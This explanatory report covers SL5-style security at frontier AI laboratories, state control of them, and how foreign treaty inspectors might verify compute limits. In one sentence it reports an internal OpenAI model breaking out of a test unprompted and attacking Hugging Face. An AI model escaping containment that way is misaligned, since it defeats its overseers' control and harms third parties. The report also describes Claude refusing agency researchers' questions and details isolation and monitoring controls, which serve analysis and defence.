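# Classified-Level Security at Frontier AI Laboratories and Foreign Inspection

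## What do secret sites and foreign inspectors each require?

Frontier laboratories are the companies or state bodies that develop the most capable AI models. Some policymakers and researchers want them to adopt classified-level security, which means the vetted staff, restricted rooms and isolated networks that governments use to protect secrets. Others want states to agree on limits for AI and send foreign inspectors into the same laboratories to check compliance. A laboratory subject to both would have to admit these inspectors under security rules written largely to keep foreign governments out.

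Suppose the United States and China have agreed that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and a Chinese inspector arrives at an American company to check. The company follows the security rules of a national laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos. To do her job, the inspector needs to count the chips in the machine hall, read the records of recent training runs and talk to the engineers who ran them. But the guard at the gate is required to ask for a security clearance, which she does not have.

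### How a classified site works

The main American classification rules come from President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

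A person may see classified information only if a government agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for a particular task. The eligibility finding, called a personnel clearance, rests on a background investigation and sometimes a polygraph test. Someone who already holds the information decides separately whether the person meets the last condition, called need-to-know, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file.

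The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of American federal regulations, requires private companies that hold government secrets to have a facility clearance. This is an official finding that a company is eligible to hold secrets up to a given level. The company must be organised under American law and operate on American territory. Its senior manager, its security officer and the officer responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. Foreign ownership, control or influence can disqualify it. The company may not clear its whole workforce as a precaution, because the manual limits requests to the minimum number of employees and rules out building up "a cache of cleared employees". Non-citizens can receive a limited authorisation, up to the level of Secret, but it is meant for people who need some access for their regular duties. That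 fits a foreign specialist employed by the company much better than an inspector sent by a rival government.

Sensitive compartmented information is classified intelligence, or material derived from intelligence sources and methods, that agencies protect with extra access controls. Under *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), staff may process, store, use or discuss it only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. An official of the responsible intelligence agency must accredit the room before anyone uses it, and a different official must approve any waiver of the building standards. ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, a companion standard, describes accreditation as the start of continuous monitoring and periodic re-evaluation. An inspector's power meter bolted to a rack in a SCIF would presumably also need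 the accrediting official's approval.

The 2009 order also requires computer systems that handle classified information to keep out unauthorised people and protect the data from tampering. In practice, agencies run these systems on networks with no connection to the public internet. The rules are still changing. Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new government-wide framework for securing these systems, with the National Security Agency as the national manager for their cybersecurity.

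People without clearances do enter classified sites, for example to repair the air conditioning. A cleared employee escorts them, and staff put papers away and blank their screens along the route. They do this because the eCFR manual defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a visitor can have access without asking for anything. The manual also covers contracts in which nobody needs the classified information, if physical measures cannot stop people on the job from seeing or overhearing it. The inspector in the example therefore poses a security problem even while walking to the machine hall.

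### What an inspector does

An inspector examines a site on behalf of another state or an international organisation, and the inspected state is the host. Some agreements need no inspectors. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had none because governments thought a fleet could not be built in secret. Computation is much easier to hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites, spies and other methods a state can use alone cannot reliably show whether another state is following rules on AI, so the host has to cooperate.

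Cooperation usually begins with a declaration, in which the host lists its sites, equipment and activities. The inspector checks this list by counting machines, reading records, interviewing staff and taking measurements, such as the electricity that a hall of chips draws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, breaks the job into parts for agreements on large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. For declared work, the inspector has to establish that the host trained each model as it claims and that the model has the properties the rules demand. For undeclared work, she has to account for all the chips in known data centres and satisfy herself that no hidden data centres exist.

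The same paper sets out six ways of gathering the evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features and the monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or good at lying those people are.

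Looking for undeclared activity is the hard part of any inspection. Showing that no team anywhere in the country is doing forbidden work takes far more evidence than demonstrating a capability, and Harack and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a basic difficulty of verification. Counting chips partly addresses the problem, because the stock of chips is finite and a secret programme can use only those the inspector hasn't accounted for. If the country has 100,000 chips and the inspector can explain the use of 95,000, at most 5,000 are left for cheating. This limit is reliable only if the inspector knows the true total, which secret chip production would raise without her knowledge. The method also gives her a reason to ask for more access at every visit, since accounting for the chips in another room lowers the limit.

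### Where the two lists overlap

From the same building, a rival intelligence service would most want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. Next would be algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a laboratory train better models or train them more cheaply. The service would also want the training data and the security layouts, which show where the cameras, locks and network boundaries are. Customers' data would be another target because they may include confidential information from other companies and government departments.

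The inspector's requirements look more modest. To check a limit on training, she might need chip counts, job logs (records of which computations ran on which chips and for how long), training records (the code, data and settings behind a model) and the results of tests on the finished model. Almost all of this information also has other uses.

| What the inspector might need | What it shows about the agreement | What else a rival could learn from it |
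|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | The most computation the host could have done | National computing capacity; targets for sabotage or cyber attack |
| Job logs | How much computation each training run used | The pace of research; how heavily customers use the system |
| Training records | Whether the declared run really produced the model | Algorithmic secrets; the make-up of the training data |
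| Test results | Whether the model meets the agreed conditions | The model's strengths, and weaknesses that an attacker could use |
| Staff interviews | Whether people's accounts match the declaration | Who the key researchers are and what they know |

The two sets of requirements overlap most in the third row. Baker and colleagues write that confidentiality has to protect models, data and code, and that verification has to establish which models, data and code the host used. An inspector does not need to take away a copy of the weights, but a person or device has to confirm that the model being tested is the one the declared run produced.

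Chip counts are easier, at least at a commercial company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Harack and colleagues agree about armed forces, since a military that depends on its chips will not want an adversary to know where they all are. But they think businesses might tolerate precise location checks. They regard algorithms as potentially extremely sensitive.

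A limit on training is hard to verify without involving customers' data. A developer could split one large training run into many small jobs and scatter them among ordinary customer work. Ruling that out requires examining at least a sample of the small jobs, some of which belong to customers.

Under the 2009 White House order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal separately. An inspector's notes could therefore become classified as they accumulate, even if each number in them is harmless on its own.

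Access that reveals whether a state is complying can also reveal secrets that the other side could exploit. This is called the transparency–security trade-off. Harack and colleagues relate its severity to how sensitive the information is, how much the inspector sees beyond what the agreement requires, and how much foreign intelligence already knows. If spies have already learned everything that a visit would expose, the visit does the host no further harm. At the other extreme, they cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would learn how his personal security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him. Commercial secrets can also impede verification. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because effective checks would have exposed the biotechnology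 industry's trade secrets.

Managed access, one of the two main ways negotiators ease the trade-off, is inspection under agreed limits. The host may cover a piece of equipment, fix the route through the building, or let the inspector choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. These limits protect secrets unrelated to the agreement but also leave places where a cheat could hide something, so both sides bargain over the limits.

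An information barrier is a device or procedure that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an answer agreed in advance, such as yes or no. Such devices are hard to trust, because the host fears that they leak and the inspector fears that the host has rigged them. For AI, the closest existing equivalent may be confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. The developer supplies a model, the evaluator supplies a set of test questions, and both review the program that will run one against the other. Each side then learns the final result but nothing about the other's input. The Board adds that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount.

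### Security, classification and ownership

Debates about "locking down" AI laboratories often run together three arrangements that can exist separately.

A company can achieve strong security without government involvement by vetting its staff, isolating its networks and guarding its doors, as banks do. RAND's Security Level 5, the highest of its five levels of AI security, describes this kind of protection but gives no legal status to what is protected.

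Legal classification is a status that a government official gives to information. The 2009 White House order allows it only if the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money on its own chips does not obviously pass that test, however well the company guards it. A government contract could change that, and perhaps so could legal powers strong enough to amount to control. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, so they could not classify one company's methods merely to keep them from its competitors. For nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act creates a separate category, Restricted Data, which the eCFR manual defines as covering all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, regardless of who owns the data. The 2009 order has no equivalent category for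 AI.

State ownership is a separate matter from secrecy. Privately owned contractors work with classified information every day, and the industrial security manual exists for them. A state can also own an institution that has few secrets, such as a public university. State control falls between private freedom and public ownership, and means government power over a laboratory's staff, releases or research, whoever holds the shares. The statement of policy in the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, imposes neither classification nor state ownership. The stated policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector". According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure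 access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

Who can admit a foreign inspector depends on whether the laboratory's information is classified and who owns the site. If a private company has strong security but no classified information, its managers can decide, within the limits of export law. If the information is classified, the government has to approve its release. The 2009 order allows the government to pass classified information to foreign governments and international organisations, for instance at the direction of the President. If the state owns the laboratory, the government that signed the agreement also runs the site, so it has no separate company to persuade.

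## What would classified-level security change at an AI laboratory?

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for guarding a frontier laboratory like a secret government site. It adapts the building rules for intelligence facilities and much of the government's approach to vetting for a private company that applies them to itself, and it leaves out legal classification. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, has no provision for treaty inspectors, but its rules on visitors, equipment and data would cover anyone who came to check an agreement.

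### Five levels of attacker

SL5 is the highest level on a scale that RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories by their resources. Each security level should protect against one category. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of leading state cyber agencies, and Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. Thiergart and colleagues describe this last attacker as about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

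RAND limited the 2024 study to model weights, partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few people need to read them directly. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to unpublished methods and warns that a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen can reveal some of them. Guards can stop a visiting inspector from leaving with terabytes of data, but they can't search her for an idea she read on a whiteboard.

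Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces the nine classes of attack from the 2024 study, which Nevo co-authored. Several involve software: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining or bypassing access controls, and exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI. Others involve reaching isolated networks, breaking into buildings or corrupting suppliers. The remaining class is human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion but also "organizationally approved access". A treaty inspector would have that kind of access, so a security officer working from this list would count her as a threat even if she had done nothing wrong.

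### The laboratories in late 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier laboratories falls short of SL5. It expects that on the present path laboratories will automate AI research before they reach that level. Nevo finds that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. In the 2025 safety frameworks that Nevo examined, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models.

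*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes every American frontier laboratory as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the witnesses are anonymous and parts of the published text are redacted. Harris and Harris also report that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat since an earlier investigation ended in 2024.

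Official standards are still being drafted. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists presentations on the SL5 Standard, on a RAND standard for Level 3 and on a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST also published draft guidance on AI data centres that month. A law firm's alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the guidance as a response to the Trump administration's call for high-security data-centre standards.

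Leicht's *Locked Down* recounts that, the same summer, OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test, without being told to, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The model would have had no direct route to its target from a network with no outside connections, but the incident showed that practice was far from that level of isolation.

### The network and the weights

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, is a non-profit group that includes data-centre operators, government specialists and security staff from frontier laboratories. It wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the standard therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

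The standard protects "covered models", which each laboratory designates for itself, and any research or software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It also protects the models' inputs, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which a rival could use to imitate a model.

A laboratory that followed the standard would do this work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The network could still span several buildings, such as an office in San Francisco and a data centre elsewhere. Within it, smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves would hold the covered models and every machine that needs direct access to their weights. Only software that the laboratory had tested and cryptographically signed would be allowed to run in an enclave. Engineers would not be allowed to write and run code there interactively, so they would experiment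 on the wider network.

Each enclave must stay within one facility. A laboratory may have several enclaves but may not link them directly by network, so staff must carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, and they ask for creative solutions.

Traffic between buildings has to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. Cables that carry enclave traffic outside the secured perimeter run through hardened conduits with alarms. Chips inside an enclave also encrypt the data they send to one another.

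Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft standard gives no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model. The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out takes more than six years, even if nobody notices, while a 10-megabyte file of test results takes about 17 minutes. The protection fails if the model is not much larger than the outputs that staff legitimately need to send, and the standard then calls for other controls.

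### Staff, rooms and suppliers

The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). All staff fill in a private version of the SF-86, the background disclosure form for American security clearances. Staff at the top two levels and their referees also sit for interviews. The laboratory repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts. Two people must approve each sensitive operation on a covered model, and a SenL-5 custodian must take part if the operation involves the weights.

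Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation. They suggest that laboratories may need government help through classified contracts, information-sharing or new legal authority. Under a later working draft of the SL5 Task Force's vetting rule, laboratories could either enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff under its existing powers, or use the industry's own system of sensitivity levels. The Task Force considers the partnership stronger. Government cooperation could also give laboratories better encryption devices and access to trusted chip suppliers.

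The draft does not exclude foreign nationals. It leaves open how a laboratory should apply an equivalent standard of screening to people who are not American citizens or who work in offices abroad.

Everyone who uses the protected network must do so inside a Red Zone, a shielded enclosure built to the rules for SCIFs. Staff and visitors enter through a mantrap, a small vestibule with interlocking doors that admits only the authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden inside. Racks that process covered models need shielding that reduces the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

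The supply-chain rules require the laboratory to assess its suppliers, look for counterfeit parts and physically examine critical hardware, for example with X-rays. The rules also cover data from outside, which the laboratory must keep in a separate staging area until software, and in doubtful cases a person, has checked it for content designed to corrupt a model. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet detect such content reliably when the attacker is sophisticated.

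### What an inspector could still do

Applied to the inspector who wants to count chips, read records and test a model, the controls have uneven effects.

| Control | Entering | Bringing an instrument | Reading logs | Carrying results out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Little effect | The device cannot report home online | Only from a secured room | By hand, on paper or a drive |
| Weight enclaves | Little effect | Her software needs the laboratory's tests and signature | Approved queries only | Results must cross the enclave boundary |
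| Single-facility rule | A visit to each site with an enclave | Separate equipment for each site | Fewer sites to search for one run | Little effect |
| Paired encryptors, encrypted chip links | Little effect | A tap on a cable records scrambled data | Little effect | Little effect |
| Bandwidth limit | Little effect | Continuous detailed readings may be too large to send | Bulk copying is very slow | Short summaries pass easily |
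| Staff levels and escorts | Allowed with a SenL-5 escort | Staff watch and record its use | Staff see what she reads | Staff know what she has collected |
| Red Zones | Through a mantrap | No wireless link, camera or microphone | On the laboratory's wired equipment | No photographs or recordings |
| Supply-chain checks | Little effect | The laboratory examines the device first | Little effect | Little effect |
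| Screening of incoming data | Little effect | Staff may see her test questions in advance | Little effect | Little effect |

Entry is easier than the comparison with a classified site suggests. Under the SL5 Standard, anyone below SenL-5 can enter a Red Zone if a SenL-5 holder escorts them continuously and the laboratory logs everything they do. The rule applies equally to the laboratory's own SenL-4 staff and visiting repair engineers, and it does not depend on nationality. Visits do require scarce staff, since two authorised individuals must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Three inspectors working in separate rooms would probably occupy six of the most trusted employees.

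Measuring equipment would be much harder to use. On an encrypted link, the traffic taps that Baker and colleagues describe could show how much data passed between chips and when, but they could not read the data unless the laboratory shared the keys. Power sensors have a similar problem, because Red Zones condition their electricity supply to stop outsiders from learning anything from the line. A meter on the main supply would presumably still show the building's total consumption, but not the finer pattern that might distinguish training from other work. If the inspector wants a sensor inside the room, the laboratory will want to take it apart first, which will give her reason to doubt that it still works as designed.

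Screening also weakens any test of the model. The standard applies it to evaluation data and prompts, including an inspector's test questions. If the questions are held in a staging area where the laboratory's staff can read them, a dishonest laboratory has time to prepare its model for them.

The staff rules hinder interviews and whistleblowing. An engineer at SenL-3 or above who talks to a foreign inspector must report it as a foreign contact. Reporting a scheduled interview is a formality, but an employee who wants to disclose a violation privately must either tell the employer about the contact or break the access agreement.

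Some of the controls would help an inspector. Chips in an enclave must be able to prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, and the laboratory must check these proofs continuously and keep a log that reveals tampering. Such a log is much better evidence than an ordinary company record. The single-facility rule also narrows the search, since a large training run on covered models should be in one building. Both advantages depend on the host following the standard, and a host running a secret programme would be unlikely to put it in an SL5 facility that inspectors knew about. The proofs also rely on keys that the manufacturer built into the chip, so a Chinese inspector at an American laboratory would have to trust an American chip company.

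### Strong security or legal classification

The SL5 Standard comes closest to legal classification where it suggests that laboratories might obtain better vetting through classified contracts. If a laboratory took such a contract to get its guards and engineers vetted, some of its research might later become classified, depending on the contract's terms.

Like the standard, Nevo asks for strong security instead of classified models, but gives the state a larger role. Nevo proposes a national programme, led from the White House, in which defence and intelligence agencies would help companies secure their software, chips, staff and buildings. Key employees would get clearances faster so that agencies could share classified warnings about threats with them. The classified information would be what the government knows about the attackers, so the company's model could stay unclassified. The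 programme would end with SL5 data centres that the government owns and private partners help to run, much as contractors run the national laboratories. Officials could more easily claim that the government controls the information at those sites, and so classify it.

Harris and Harris start from a national superintelligence project, a government-backed effort to build AI far more capable than people. They raise nationalisation and government contracts as possible forms. Either would give officials stronger grounds for classification. They also tie security to offensive intelligence work, since they want the project to disrupt similar projects in rival states. A laboratory with that mission would be much harder to open to a Chinese inspector than one that only guarded its weights well, because the inspector might be visiting the people responsible for sabotaging her own country's programme.

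*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington should take responsibility for the laboratories' security and stop leaving it to companies as a business decision. A government could do this without classifying any models. The June 2026 executive order already mixes the approaches. It creates a classified process for designating models with strong cyber capabilities but rules out compulsory licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

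### Cost, speed and foreign staff

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes starting with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones. Nevo thinks companies are unlikely to pay for this protection themselves, because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less. A former OpenAI researcher made a similar argument to Harris and Harris, guessing that the company's leaders expected little punishment for bad security and feared losing the race if they improved it. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

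Harris and Harris concede that their plan would be expensive, disruptive and politically fraught, but argue that it would be far worse for China to build superintelligence first or for America to lose control of its own. This argument justifies almost any expense or disruption if superintelligence is close and theft could decide who gets it. A reader who doubts either point has less reason to accept the plan.

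Security also slows research. Engineers lose interactive access to the machines that hold the weights, and large transfers between sites wait for a courier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says some ordinary monitoring techniques may be infeasible at the data rates AI requires. Every hour that a laboratory keeps its chips idle after a suspected breach is also expensive.

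Nevo proposes "optionality," in which laboratories develop the tools and buildings now but use the strictest ones only if AI becomes important enough to national security. This preparation need not slow current research much. But a laboratory that switches to SL5 in a crisis will have to accept restrictions that slow its work when it most wants to move quickly.

Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to provide more of their value inside the laboratory, by automating research, and less from serving customers. An isolated network suits internal research, but customers cannot reach a model on a machine with no outside connection. RAND's 2024 study assumed that frontier models would normally have to be available online and noted that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A laboratory that sells its one flagship model would therefore have to give up those sales or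 keep a second copy of the weights under weaker protection.

The dispute over foreign-born staff depends on how many there are, but the advocates of tighter security give no figure. Harris and Harris write in their summary only that "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. They believe Chinese intelligence can recruit researchers through family and financial ties to mainland China, including researchers who are American citizens. A citizens-only rule would therefore remove many researchers and still miss part of the risk they describe. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that laboratories can protect national security and keep recruiting from abroad if they vet people according to risk. That seems the better approach, but laboratories would need a way to screen people whose records and relatives are in another country,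 a question the SL5 draft leaves open.

A laboratory that employs vetted Chinese researchers could hardly justify refusing an escorted Chinese inspector because of her nationality alone. A stronger reason to refuse her is that she openly works for a foreign government, which vetting is supposed to rule out for employees.

Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and thinks governments will inevitably take greater control of frontier AI. But he fears that once the laboratories are secure, unexamined trust in the state would leave the technology with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

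## How much state control is proposed, and how much exists?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state control as a continuum, with the seizure of a company at the far end. Long before a seizure, officials can gain power over who holds a model, who uses it and when it is released. Each step can also change who is able to admit a foreign inspector.

### From voluntary tests to a government project

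| Form of control, lightest first | What the government gains | Who decides whether a foreigner may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | An early look at a model, if the company agrees | The company, within export law |
| Mandatory security rules | Power over how the company guards its staff, rooms and networks | The company if the visitor meets the rules; otherwise the regulator |
| Embedded officials | Daily knowledge of the research, perhaps with a veto | The company, unless the officials can veto visitors |
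| Equity stake | A share of the profits, sometimes with votes or a board seat | The company's managers, unless the state's shares carry special rights |
| Compelled production | First call on the company's models, chips or staff | The company for ordinary work; the government for classified work |
| Single government project | Command of research, staff and releases | The government |

Mandatory security rules could help an inspection if they followed the SL5 draft's escort rule, or block it if they followed the stricter rules for classified sites. If Congress imposed the stricter kind on private laboratories, a company could break the law by admitting a foreign inspector, unless the rules contained an exception for treaty inspectors.

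The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power stations, which is a civilian precedent for embedded officials. In AI, company staff have also worked inside government. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China. The NSA would have good reason to keep a Chinese inspector away from that work, though she would understandably want to ask about it.

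In June 2026, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading laboratories, and the US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. An ordinary shareholder has no say over who visits a company, but a government that profits from the company's trade secrets has another reason to protect them.

The main American law for compelling production is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies put government orders first. In 2023, President Biden used it for a much milder purpose, requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. The law a government invokes is therefore a poor indicator of how much control it is taking.

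In a single government project, the state would produce the research, so officials could classify much of it under the 2009 order. Companies would have no power to offer or refuse visits by inspectors.

### The proposals and their reasons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He was forecasting as much as recommending. He expected Washington to start a project by 2027 or 2028, with the laboratories joining more or less voluntarily and the core researchers moving into a secure facility. He thought that no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that private executives should not control something so powerful. He also thought America needed a clear lead over China to have time for safety work. Once ahead, America would offer other countries a share of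 the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. Checking compliance would presumably mean inspecting their laboratories much more than the American one.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work). The detailed measures mostly concerned money and supplies: multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating for AI equipment in defence procurement. Congress could adopt all of them and still leave the research in private hands.

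Other analysts expect what they call soft nationalisation, in which officials gradually add powers as their security worries grow and take ownership only if everything else fails. These analysts doubt that the wartime nuclear programme is much of a model for the AI industry, which has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of staff. The Cairo Review predicts that reporting and testing will come first, followed by government influence over releases and users, and then by classified development and priority access to chips and power. The laboratories would come to resemble defence contractors, with private owners, security-cleared staff and duties to the state in a crisis.

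It lists four events that could speed this up: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning.

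Soft nationalisation could be the most confusing arrangement for an inspector because several bodies would share the power to refuse her access, whereas in a government project she would know whom to ask. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision together.

In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies' work come under public control if they fail as investments. They think this may happen because the companies' models cost a great deal to train, go out of date within months and compete with free models only slightly behind them. Secrecy plays no part in their case for public ownership. Research would pass to public agencies run like national laboratories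 and overseen by Congress, and data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity supply. Public models could then be open and transparent, and the agencies could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

An agency of this kind would have much less to hide from an inspector. But Los Alamos, which does classified work, is a national laboratory too, and Schneier and Sanders do not explain how a public agency should handle a model that is good at hacking. Officials might well classify it, so public ownership would not guarantee openness.

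### The case against centralisation

A takeover would be slow and expensive. The Cairo Review lists compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and constitutional questions among the problems a government would have to resolve. The laboratories are also tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, so officials could not simply remove the research team and leave the rest running.

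Critics also fear that a merged project would end the competition that made American laboratories strong. Schneier and Sanders would match salaries to civil service pay and let dissatisfied employees leave for any private laboratories that remain. That is fair to taxpayers, but the public agency could lose many of its best researchers.

The political objection is more serious. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes a scenario in which a president secretly gives the Republican Party early access to the best models before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The paper is criticizing the present voluntary system, which has no published rules. The danger therefore does not depend on state ownership, and informal control may be worse in this respect, because a court has nothing to review when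 a company gives in to a private request.

The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing each treat the other's growing state control of AI as proof of a military programme. A single American project would make that reading very hard to dispute. It would make inspection easier by leaving fewer sites to visit, but it would also remove the rival companies, customers and private auditors who might otherwise notice a violation.

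### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test of American state power over a frontier laboratory grew out of a contract negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI. He publicly declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

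The designation allowed the government to stop using Anthropic's products and to bar its contractors from using them. It rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it under both. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the two rulings. In August, a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused one of the laws and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

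The appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence they accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a live operation could lead to deaths. The majority did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required it.

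Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported it, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before doing the review the law requires, and that companies would stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for doing so. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

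Throughout the dispute the government acted as a customer. It did not take over Anthropic's research or decide who could enter its buildings. The ruling could still affect inspections, because a company with defence business would have to consider how the Pentagon might react if the company let Chinese visitors into its data centre. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could try to exclude that company without showing that anyone there was disloyal.

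### Executive Order 14409

While the courts considered the case, the administration arranged to see new models before the public did. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which focused mainly on cybersecurity after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

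The order put the NSA in charge of a group of agencies with 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The group also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting three other officials. This gives an intelligence agency a role that a civilian body such as NIST might have had.

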